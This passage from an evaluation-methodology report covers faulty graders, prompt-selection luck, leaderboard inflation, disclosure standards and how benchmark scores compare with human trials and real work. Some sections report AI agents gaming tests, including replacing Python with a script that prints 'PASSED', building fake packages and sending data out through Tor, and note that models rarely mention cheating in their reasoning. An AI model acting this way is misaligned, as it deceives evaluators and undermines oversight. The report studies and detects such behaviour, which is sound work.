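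The same faulty grader can overstate one model's ability and understate another's. Let p be the share of tasks a model really solves, r the share of correct solutions the grader rejects, and a the share of incorrect solutions it accepts. Then

score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

Suppose the grader rejects 15% of correct answers (r) and accepts 5% of incorrect ones (a). If Larch solves 60% of the tasks, it scores 53%. A model that solves 10% scores 13%, and one that solves 95% scores 81%. If the error rates are the same for all models, wrongly rejected answers affect the score more as models improve, and wrongly accepted ones affect it less.

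Leaked answers can give a model an unfair lead when a test is overly strict. If the model's training data included a requirement that the task doesn't state, the model may pass a test that an equally capable model fails. OpenAI found evidence of this on SWE-bench Verified.

### Catching the false successes

Transcripts are the best place to check for cheating and looked-up answers. A tester who runs the scaffold can record every command the model requests, so API access is usually enough for this. The main difficulty is the volume of transcripts. CAISI warns that reading them all by hand can take too long and that spot checks may miss rare events.

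CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes using AI reviewers to look for cheating in transcripts. Each reviewer gets a list of known kinds of cheating for the benchmark, examples of what to count or ignore, and a category for anything else. People then checked the successful cheating that CAISI reported. Reading transcripts can also reveal faults that lower scores. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that AISI found refusals and problems with tools when it analysed 6,390 transcripts.

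A transcript may not show that the model remembered an answer from training. Cheating can also be hard to recognise from the model's explanation. AISI found that models often did not discuss cheating in their reasoning and, when asked afterwards, called it wrong less than half the time. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating affected the results, but it can't guarantee this.

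Cutting off network access shows how much a model depends on looking up answers, but the model may still remember an answer or find it in files supplied with the task. It can also lead to new kinds of cheating. In Dan and colleagues' tests, some agents that couldn't download a software package made a fake one. Their work passed in the environment they had been using but failed when the testers moved only the submitted code to a clean copy.

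A clean copy also prevents other tricks. Under the old grading system, a program could get full marks without repairing anything by replacing Python with a script that printed "PASSED". But a clean copy doesn't reveal a fake package inside the submitted code, so Dan and colleagues also inspect the submissions.

Cutting off internet access can remove legitimate help as well as answers, because programmers normally read documentation and install packages online. AISI left the internet on in one hacking evaluation because a capable human attacker would have it. Its security monitoring later flagged data leaving a test system through the Tor anonymity network. Testers who want realistic conditions therefore have to accept some risk to other systems and read the transcripts more carefully.

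Private tasks reduce both kinds of leakage, and a much lower score on private tasks than on equally difficult public ones suggests contamination. Private tasks sent through an API still reach the developer's servers, so they stay private only if the developer keeps them out of training. Testers can also alter public tasks. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) changes values in some public tests so that a model can't pass by copying the published results into its program.

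Keeping tasks private doesn't fix a bad grader. CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, the hacking test in which GPT-4o overwhelmed the server, includes private tasks. Hamin and Edelman still found successful cheating in at least 4.8% of its runs, the highest rate they reported. Outsiders also can't audit private tasks as they can the public part of SWE-Bench Pro.

Testers can look for grading faults by submitting work whose quality they already know. Dan and colleagues had a second engineer, who had not seen the original task or solution, follow each revised instruction, and they accepted the revision only if the engineer's work passed the hidden tests. This catches tests that reject correct work. To catch tests that accept wrong work, testers have to submit bad solutions on purpose. *Multi-step SWE* reports its developers' attempts to get full marks from their own graders without doing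 the tasks.

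## Does choosing the best prompt or scaffold inflate the result?

Choosing the best prompt or scaffold can inflate a score even if the model didn't cheat and the grader made no mistakes. A tester who tries 20 prompts on 100 tasks and publishes only the best result may report a score about 9 points above that prompt's true score. The excess comes from luck, and testing the chosen prompt on new tasks removes it.

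### How much luck adds

Suppose Larch, the invented model, solves 60% of a large pool of tasks with any of 20 prompts. A tester runs each prompt on 100 tasks. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 points, so some prompts will score about 55% and others about 65% by chance. The tester picks the highest score, which is almost certainly above 60% only because of chance.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. On average, the winning score exceeds the prompt's true rate by

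excess = m × SE × √(1 − ρ)

SE is the standard error, ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two prompts, and m is the average value of the largest of several random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 20 draws, m is 1.87. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the excess is 1.87 × 4.9, or about 9 points, so Larch appears to solve 69% of the tasks.

The prompts' errors are rarely independent, because testers normally try every prompt on the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy, all the scores rise together. This shared error doesn't affect which prompt scores highest, and it averages out to zero over many sets of tasks. Only the error specific to each prompt inflates the highest score. When the correlation between the prompts' errors, ρ, is 0.5, the prompt-specific part has a standard error of 4.9 × √0.5, or about 3.5 points, and the excess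 falls to about 6.5 points.

| Prompts tried | Excess with independent errors (points) | Excess with a correlation of 0.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 9.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 12.3 | 8.7 |

Four times as many tasks would halve every figure in the table.

The formula assumes that the prompts are equally good, that their errors follow a bell curve of the same width, and that the tester chooses from a fixed list. Real prompts differ in quality. If the true rates of the 20 prompts average 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and their errors are independent, the winner will score about 73% on average but have a true rate of about 67%. About half of its 13-point gain over the average prompt is luck, and the rest is a real difference in quality. If one prompt were far better than the others, it would almost always win, and luck would add almost nothing to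 its score on average. Nine points is therefore close to the most that luck would add, on average, to the best of 20 fixed prompts on 100 tasks like these.

Testers who rewrite the prompt after reading failed runs may inflate the score more than the formula predicts, because they can add hints that help only on the tasks in those runs. Choosing can also make a score too low. A developer who wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability could publish the lowest of 20 scores, which by the same arithmetic would be about 9 points below the true score.

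### Searching on one set and reporting on another

Luck raised the winning prompt's score on the tasks used in the search, but that luck doesn't carry over to different tasks. If the tester runs the prompt on 100 new tasks, its expected score is its true rate, which is 60% when all the prompts are equally good and about 67% when they differ. A single result still has a standard error of nearly 5 points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

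In ordinary machine learning, researchers keep test data separate partly because a model can memorise its training data. Changing a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, but *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that researchers still need separate test data, because otherwise they choose the prompt using the same data they use to calculate the score.

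When a tester has only one set of tasks, trying 100 prompts is more likely to turn up a good one than trying two, but the winning score will also depend more on luck. Someone who tries a single prompt gets an unbiased score for what may be a poor setup. With two sets, the tester can search as hard as they like on one and report the score from the other, as METR's elicitation guidelines recommend. The tester has to fix the prompt, scaffold and settings before looking at the second set. If they switch to the runner-up after a disappointing result, the second set has become part of the search.

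If there are too few tasks for two full sets, the tester can split them in half in many different ways. For each split, the tester chooses the best prompt on one half and scores it on the other, then averages the scores across splits. The average estimates how well the method of choosing prompts works, since the tester may choose different prompts on different splits.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured the winner's curse in real prompt searches. They applied two search methods to eleven open models, each small enough to run on one graphics card, using mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. When they chose and scored the best prompt on the same questions, its score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method.

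Luck accounts for only part of that gap. The reference value is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, and better prompts get only slightly more weight. A prompt that scores 35% gets about 10% more weight than one that scores 25%. Much of the gap may therefore be a real difference between the best prompt and a typical one.

In a better comparison, Zhang and colleagues chose the prompt on one half of the questions and scored it on the other. Over ten random splits, the average score was 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when they used the same questions for choosing and scoring. This difference may slightly overstate the effect of luck, since half the questions are a poorer basis for choosing. Luck therefore probably added less than a point in these searches. That is far below 9 points, perhaps because prompts tend to succeed and fail on the same questions.

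### Selection on public leaderboards

A leaderboard also selects the best of many noisy scores. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much this inflates the top score on 14 benchmarks. They drew thousands of random samples from each benchmark's tasks, re-ranked the entries on each one, and measured how far the winner's score on that sample exceeded its score on the full set. They scaled the average down because the samples were smaller than the full set.

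SWE-bench Verified had 500 tasks and 173 entries, two of which tied for the lead at 79.2%. The estimated excess was 0.9 points, which lowers their score to 78.3%. If all 173 entries had been equally good and their errors independent, the formula above would give an excess of about 5 points. The estimate is much smaller because most entries were clearly weaker than the leaders and different entries tend to fail on the same tasks.

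An excess of 0.9 points is still large compared with the gaps between entries. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues could not clearly tell the top 13 entries apart. Across the 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the two largest values came from benchmarks with only 50 tasks.

To check the method, they picked each leader using half of the tasks and scored it on the other half. The leaders' scores dropped by 2.4 points on average, and the correction reduced this error to 0.7 points. But the correction covers only the choice among published entries, each of which combines a model with a scaffold. It doesn't account for the many versions that an entry's makers may have tried before submitting one.

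Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, let some companies test several variants of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants there before it released Llama 4.

Meta's discarded scores are not public, so we know from the count that Meta could have picked a lucky score, but not how much it gained. Singh and colleagues measured the possible gain by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, a difference well within the site's margin of error, yet four other models ranked between them. A company could therefore have gained several places by publishing only the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, though some of that gap may be a real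 difference in quality.

The paper also simulates testing more variants, but it reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and only about 50 from 20 in another, so the live experiment is better evidence. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, but anyone can check the argument about identical copies. Arena scores measure which answers people prefer, which is only loosely related to most of the capabilities in this report.

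Developers can select a favorable prompt without intending to mislead. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested a range of prompts on embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that a computer can compare. For most of the models, the developer's published score was above the median score across those prompts. A developer may have reported the prompt that worked best during development. But some prompts really are better than others, so a score above the median could also come from a well-chosen prompt.

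### One model tuned and its rival not

Testing on new tasks doesn't make a comparison fair if the tester put more work into one model than the other. Suppose Larch and a rival each average 60% across possible prompts, with the same spread of true rates as before. The tester tries 20 prompts with Larch and one with the rival. Larch scores 73% and the rival 60%. On new tasks, Larch's lead drops from 13 points to about 7. The remaining 7 points are a real difference between these two setups, but they come from the tester's extra effort on Larch. The rival would probably gain as much from the same search. A fair comparison would give both models the same number of attempts or the same amount of skilled time.

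Reports about GPT-6 Astra contained a more extreme mismatch. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from a scaffold with OpenAI's memory features, while Sol's came from the standard scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard scaffold, which reduces the gap from 92 points to 55. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

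The 55-point gap is still too large for luck to plausibly explain. But a customer might see a different gap, since Sol would probably also have scored higher with memory features.

OpenAI's launch figures for Astra also changed after publication. According to TNW, Fortune compared archived copies of the announcement and found five altered figures. Astra's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Claude Fable 5.1's reported score on FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%. A draft sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches its result at maximum reasoning effort, but the published version gave 99.99%, close to its best result at any setting.

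Some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models, and OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model checkpoint, scaffold and run. That is a reasonable explanation, but the same variation lets a company choose among several scores, so it should say which run it chose.

Leaving tasks out can have a similar effect. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of technical difficulties. If a model solves 70% of 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from about 67% to 71%, a range wide enough to change its rank among models with similar scores.

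### How large a gap has to be

Even with the same prompt and scaffold, a model's coding score can depend on the computer that runs its commands. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with six levels of computing resources. The strictest level stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory or processor allowance, and the most generous had no limit. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than at the strictest level, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

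Up to about three times the recommended allowance, extra resources mainly prevented crashes, which fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%. The score barely changed, because the model would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Beyond that level, the extra resources let the model use methods that had previously been impossible. In one statistics task, some models start by installing large software packages, which under a tight limit uses up all the memory before they have written any code. Other models write the calculation themselves and need much less memory, so the resource limit can change which model scores higher.

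On SWE-bench, five times the usual memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, over 227 tasks with ten attempts each. Anthropic advises readers to distrust leads of less than 3 points on such leaderboards until the testers have documented and matched their setups. Its staff also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because the API was slower at busy times, though they didn't measure this. An outside tester can't reserve the developer's servers, so the best remedy is to spread runs over several days and report the average, since keeping the best day's score would be another form of selection.

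Randomness in the model's output adds to these differences. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. Scores from a single pass through the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points for the same model and scaffold. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even with the temperature set to zero. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, publishing the best of five passes would raise the reported score by about 1.7 points on average.

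Three points is too low a threshold for tests with few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, notes that only 14 of METR's tasks take people between one and four hours, where the best models' time horizons fell for most of 2025. One or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from under 2 hours to over 20 that reflects this uncertainty. The post adds that the task topics are public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, even unintentionally. A separate test set, which protects against lucky prompts, can't correct for this if its tasks cover the same topics.

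### What a report has to disclose

A reader who knows how many setups a tester tried can estimate the largest likely excess from the formula. Without that number, a score of 69% could be an honest measurement or the best of 20 attempts at 60%. To judge the bias, a reader needs to know:

- how many prompts, scaffolds, settings and repeated runs the testers tried, and how the rejected ones scored;
- whether they chose the setup and measured the final score on different tasks;
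- how much tuning each rival model received;
- the number of tasks and the uncertainty of the score, with an explanation for any missing tasks;
- the limits on tokens, time, memory and processing power.

Existing standards cover much of this list. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. A report must describe the prompts, tools, scaffold and sampling method. For full credit, it must also explain how the developers designed the prompts and give the resource limits. It should also include a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and either the results under alternative conditions or a statement that none were tested. McCaslin and colleagues say that routinely publishing the alternative results may discourage cherry-picking.

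However, the elicitation criterion doesn't explicitly cover how many prompts the developers tried or whether they scored the chosen one on separate tasks. A full account of the prompt design would probably include both, but a developer could describe the final prompt in detail and leave them out.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is for assessing benchmarks themselves. The checklist covers whether the tasks require the intended ability, whether the grader recognises success, and whether the benchmark's creators report its limitations. It also requires them to state the versions of any tools and detect API interruptions. All ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed had shortcomings in reporting. On an airline customer-service test, a program that returned empty answers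 passed 38% of the tasks and beat an agent based on GPT-4o. A reader would need to know this to interpret a published score of 40% on that test.

Developers' reports have only partly met these standards. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. None of the reports fully described elicitation for any test. At least one report met eight of the criteria in full, but seven criteria were not met by any report.

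OpenAI used a version of a virology test with one correct option per question, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. The test's creators later used their recommended version, which requires every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used but not that the easier format might hide an improvement, and readers had no other way to know this.

The three reports came out before STREAM and were among the most detailed of their time. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving, but it was still uneven in September 2026. That month, two Stanford researchers quoted by TNW looked up the internal hallucination test in Astra's system card and couldn't find even the number of questions.

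STREAM lets developers share sensitive details, such as a prompt that draws out dangerous knowledge, with an independent body, which then states publicly whether the elicitation was adequate. But without revealing any prompts, a developer could still publish how many it tried and whether the final score came from tasks that weren't used to choose among them.

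## Do test scores match controlled studies and real work?

Test scores match other evidence best when the real job, like the test, is clearly defined and easy to check, such as breaking into a computer network. They match it much less closely when a person has to use the model's advice or judge its work. For example, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automated tests on SWE-bench Verified.

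### Trials of people using a model

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people or tasks to different conditions by chance, so a large difference in results probably comes from the conditions. Hong and colleagues ran one in a laboratory between June and August 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 novices tasks that together imitate making a virus from genetic material. One group could use leading AI models of the time, and the other had only the internet. The main result was the share of people who completed the whole workflow, which was 5.2% with AI (four of 77) and 6.6% without it (five of 76).

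Text-based tests from the same period gave a very different impression. On the virology test from the previous section, OpenAI's o3 scored 44%, while expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities.

The trial's result and o3's 44% on the virology test can both be right, because the trial measured how well people did, while the test measured only the model. A novice has to ask the right question, recognise a good answer and carry it out by hand before the model's knowledge can help in a laboratory. In Kane's terms, going from "the model answers well" to "a novice succeeds" is a separate inference. The virology score provides no evidence for it, and the trial found little support for it with mid-2025 models.

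The trial also had little chance of detecting a moderate benefit. Suppose a workflow has five steps, and novices complete each one 50% of the time with the internet and 60% of the time with a model. The share who complete all five rises from 0.5⁵, or 3%, to 0.6⁵, or 8%. That more than doubles the success rate, but a trial would need about 370 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the real trial, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better.

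The results on individual tasks are weak evidence of a benefit of this size. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate is that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Someone who used the virology score to predict how much a model helps a novice would probably have expected a larger benefit. Newer models might help more, but this trial can't show whether they do.

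*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools, mainly the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Surveys that ask staff how much faster AI makes them are therefore weak evidence about real work.

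A slowdown is consistent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon of about an hour, because METR's horizons use the working times of people who are new to the code. On METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it (see the first section). The tasks in the trial took about two hours on average, so an outsider might have needed 10 to 36 hours. On METR's curve, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete only about 4–12% of such tasks alone. A developer can still benefit from a model that can't finish the job, but a one-hour horizon was no reason to expect large time savings.

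The slowdown may no longer exist. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. If AI helps most on those tasks, the trial underestimates its benefit.

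### What experts thought of work that passed

Some SWE-bench tests are faulty, but even a sound automated test checks only what its writer thought to check. A maintainer, who is responsible for a project's code, also has to decide whether others can understand a change and build on it.

METR compared automated tests with human review in August 2025, using 18 tasks from the developer trial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks. Reviewers judged none of its work ready to merge into the project. They estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed the tests. These changes often lacked documentation or tests of their own.

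In a larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (Whitfill, Wu and colleagues, 2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 code changes by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68% of those.

The researchers divided acceptance rates by the 68% to correct for strict or inconsistent reviewing. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, for example, the corrected rate is 50%. After this correction, maintainers would have accepted about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. The models' success rates averaged about 24 percentage points lower than under the automated grader.

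The models had only one attempt at each change, whereas a human developer can revise a rejected change using the reviewer's comments. A model might do well with the same chance. The study is therefore good evidence that SWE-bench scores overstate how much finished work a model delivers unaided, but weaker evidence about the best performance a model could achieve, because a better setup would give the model the reviewer's comments.

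Experts were also hard to satisfy when agents did research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly.

Two questions are too few to estimate a failure rate. Even if authors accepted half of such work, they would reject both results a quarter of the time. The authors may also have been harder to satisfy because they had their own answers to compare with. But the agents had completed the engineering, so a benchmark that tested only engineering would have missed whatever the authors objected to.

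### A simulated company network

Hacking tests have moved closer to real conditions than most other tests. AISI first relied on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a hacker has to find a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025) writes in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and poorly represented the monitoring that real defenders use. AISI therefore began to build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines.

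In December 2026, AISI published results from its hardest cybersecurity range, Zero Energy, which had taken five months to build. AISI had expected no model released that year to solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

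GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is fairly certain. If its true rate were below 78%, 12 independent successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The result for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, is less clear. It succeeded in every run it finished, but the unfinished runs may have been harder, so leaving them out could overstate its success rate.

Several conditions affect how far the result applies elsewhere:

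- AISI tested the models without the safeguards of the public versions. This raises the score above what an ordinary customer could achieve, but it suits an estimate of what an attacker could do.
- Nobody defended the network. A real security team could notice the intrusion and disconnect the affected machines, and it would have had about 15 hours to do so in the median run. The lack of defenders therefore makes success more likely than in a well-guarded company.
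- A configuration error gave the models wider initial access than AISI had intended. This also made the task easier, by an unknown amount.
- AISI had not planted a route for the attacker, as it had in earlier ranges. The model had to find its own, which makes the test more demanding and more like a real attack.
- AISI ran a limited number of attempts. As with its other hacking tests, better elicitation or a larger budget might have let the models do more.

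AISI describes the results as showing the models' minimum capabilities, but that minimum applies only under the test conditions, three of which made success easier. GPT-6.2 Astra could break into this network with this access and no defenders, and it might manage something harder with more effort. The result doesn't set a minimum for attacks on a company with alert security staff. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges this limit for its ranges in general, which lack active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts.

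The configuration error is a more serious objection, because a model that succeeded only through the extra access might have failed the intended test. AISI could settle this by rerunning the test with the error fixed, or by checking the transcripts to see whether each successful attack depended on the error.

AISI's failed forecast may matter most for the comparison with test scores. Its staff had seen years of results from their own hacking tests and still underestimated the next generation of models. A test on a single network gives little warning of such a jump, because a model that completes 90% of an attack fails just like one that completes 10%.

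### Longer tasks and slower feedback

METR's older task set could no longer separate the best models. METR (2026) had more than doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the enlarged set nearly saturated. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR couldn't put a firm upper limit on Claude Opus 4.6's ability because the model solved some of the hardest tasks.

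*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new measurements on 20 November. The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates, because paying people to do weeks-long tasks is expensive and slow. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

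An outside analysis shows how much errors in human times could matter. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, let the human times vary instead of treating them as exact, as METR does, and recalculated the models' horizons:

- The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.
- The confidence intervals around the horizons became 14% wider.
- If the human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A reported horizon of 40 hours could then mean anything from about 17 to 92.
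- Counting failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28–47%. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than six hours, but METR's method ignores that attempt.

The growth rate is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, as Kwa and colleagues had argued for the original data. It could still be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled testers, which would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

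The models did worse on the tasks that required judgement. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

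"None useful" may sound harsher than METR's assessment. On the same task, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The newest models therefore seem close to producing usable designs, even though METR had no use for the ones it received. Experts also reject some good human work, as the maintainers' study showed, so a fair test has to hold people's designs to the same standard.

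MIT Technology Review's article offers an explanation for the gap. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check each answer. It is much harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction. Most benchmarks also rely on automatic checking, so they mainly cover the work models have been trained on most. In Messick's terms, they are too narrow if the construct is research ability as a whole.

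The evidence for a lasting gap is still limited. METR has few judgement tasks, and Matt Putz, one of its researchers, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Improving from clearly below the bar to borderline in a year is also rapid progress, although nobody can convert it into a doubling time.

### Success on a company's own tasks

Companies can also measure how often AI agents complete the work their staff actually give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates success rates for research tasks of different lengths. The last two rows of the table are a rough calculation from those rates, using the same kind of curve as METR's:

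| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon hardly changed, but it lies far outside the range of the two groups of tasks, so it could be far off. If it is roughly right, agents improved a lot at long tasks but remained unreliable on short ones.

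The kind of work may explain some of those failures, and a single horizon does not show how success varies with it. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam focuses on the 80% horizon, which he calculates as 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google. His OpenAI figure is longer than the one OpenAI reports because he adjusted for faulty tools and for ambiguous or impossible tasks. The table also gives 16 minutes, but that figure comes from unadjusted rates for only two groups of tasks, so the match is probably a coincidence. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times Naam's figure, and about six hours for Google,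 41 times his figure.

However, much of that difference may come from different assumptions about who does the tasks. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who know the code, an outsider might take 5 to 18 times as long on the same tasks. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to between two- and sevenfold. Naam acknowledges that this could account for up to a tenfold difference, which would leave a gap of about threefold. The longer estimates also come from a general index of model ability, not from direct measurement by METR.

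The rest of the gap is probably real. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on the tasks in METR's original set, which are easier to check. Real requests can be vague. Employees may also give agents only the work they expect them to handle, in which case the success rates would overstate how often agents would succeed across research as a whole.

### Where agreement is good and where it fails

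METR's original paper lists several ways its tasks differ from real work. The tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents, and rarely limit resources or penalize mistakes. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites this list in arguing that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

That goes too far as a criticism of the trend, because success on OpenAI's own tasks also rose quickly in 2026. Test scores and real work therefore show the same direction of change, and roughly the same speed at a 50% success rate. They differ on how long a task a manager could safely hand over, particularly if the AI has to succeed 80% of the time.

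METR's list helps to explain the other results. An attack on an undefended network has a clear goal, no opponents and no penalty for a clumsy attempt, so it is unsurprising that models with high scores on hacking challenges also did well on Zero Energy. Tests cover only part of what a maintainer requires of a code change, and about half of the changes that passed the tests did not meet the maintainers' standards. In the biology trial, a novice had to act on the model's answers, and no text-based test measures that step.
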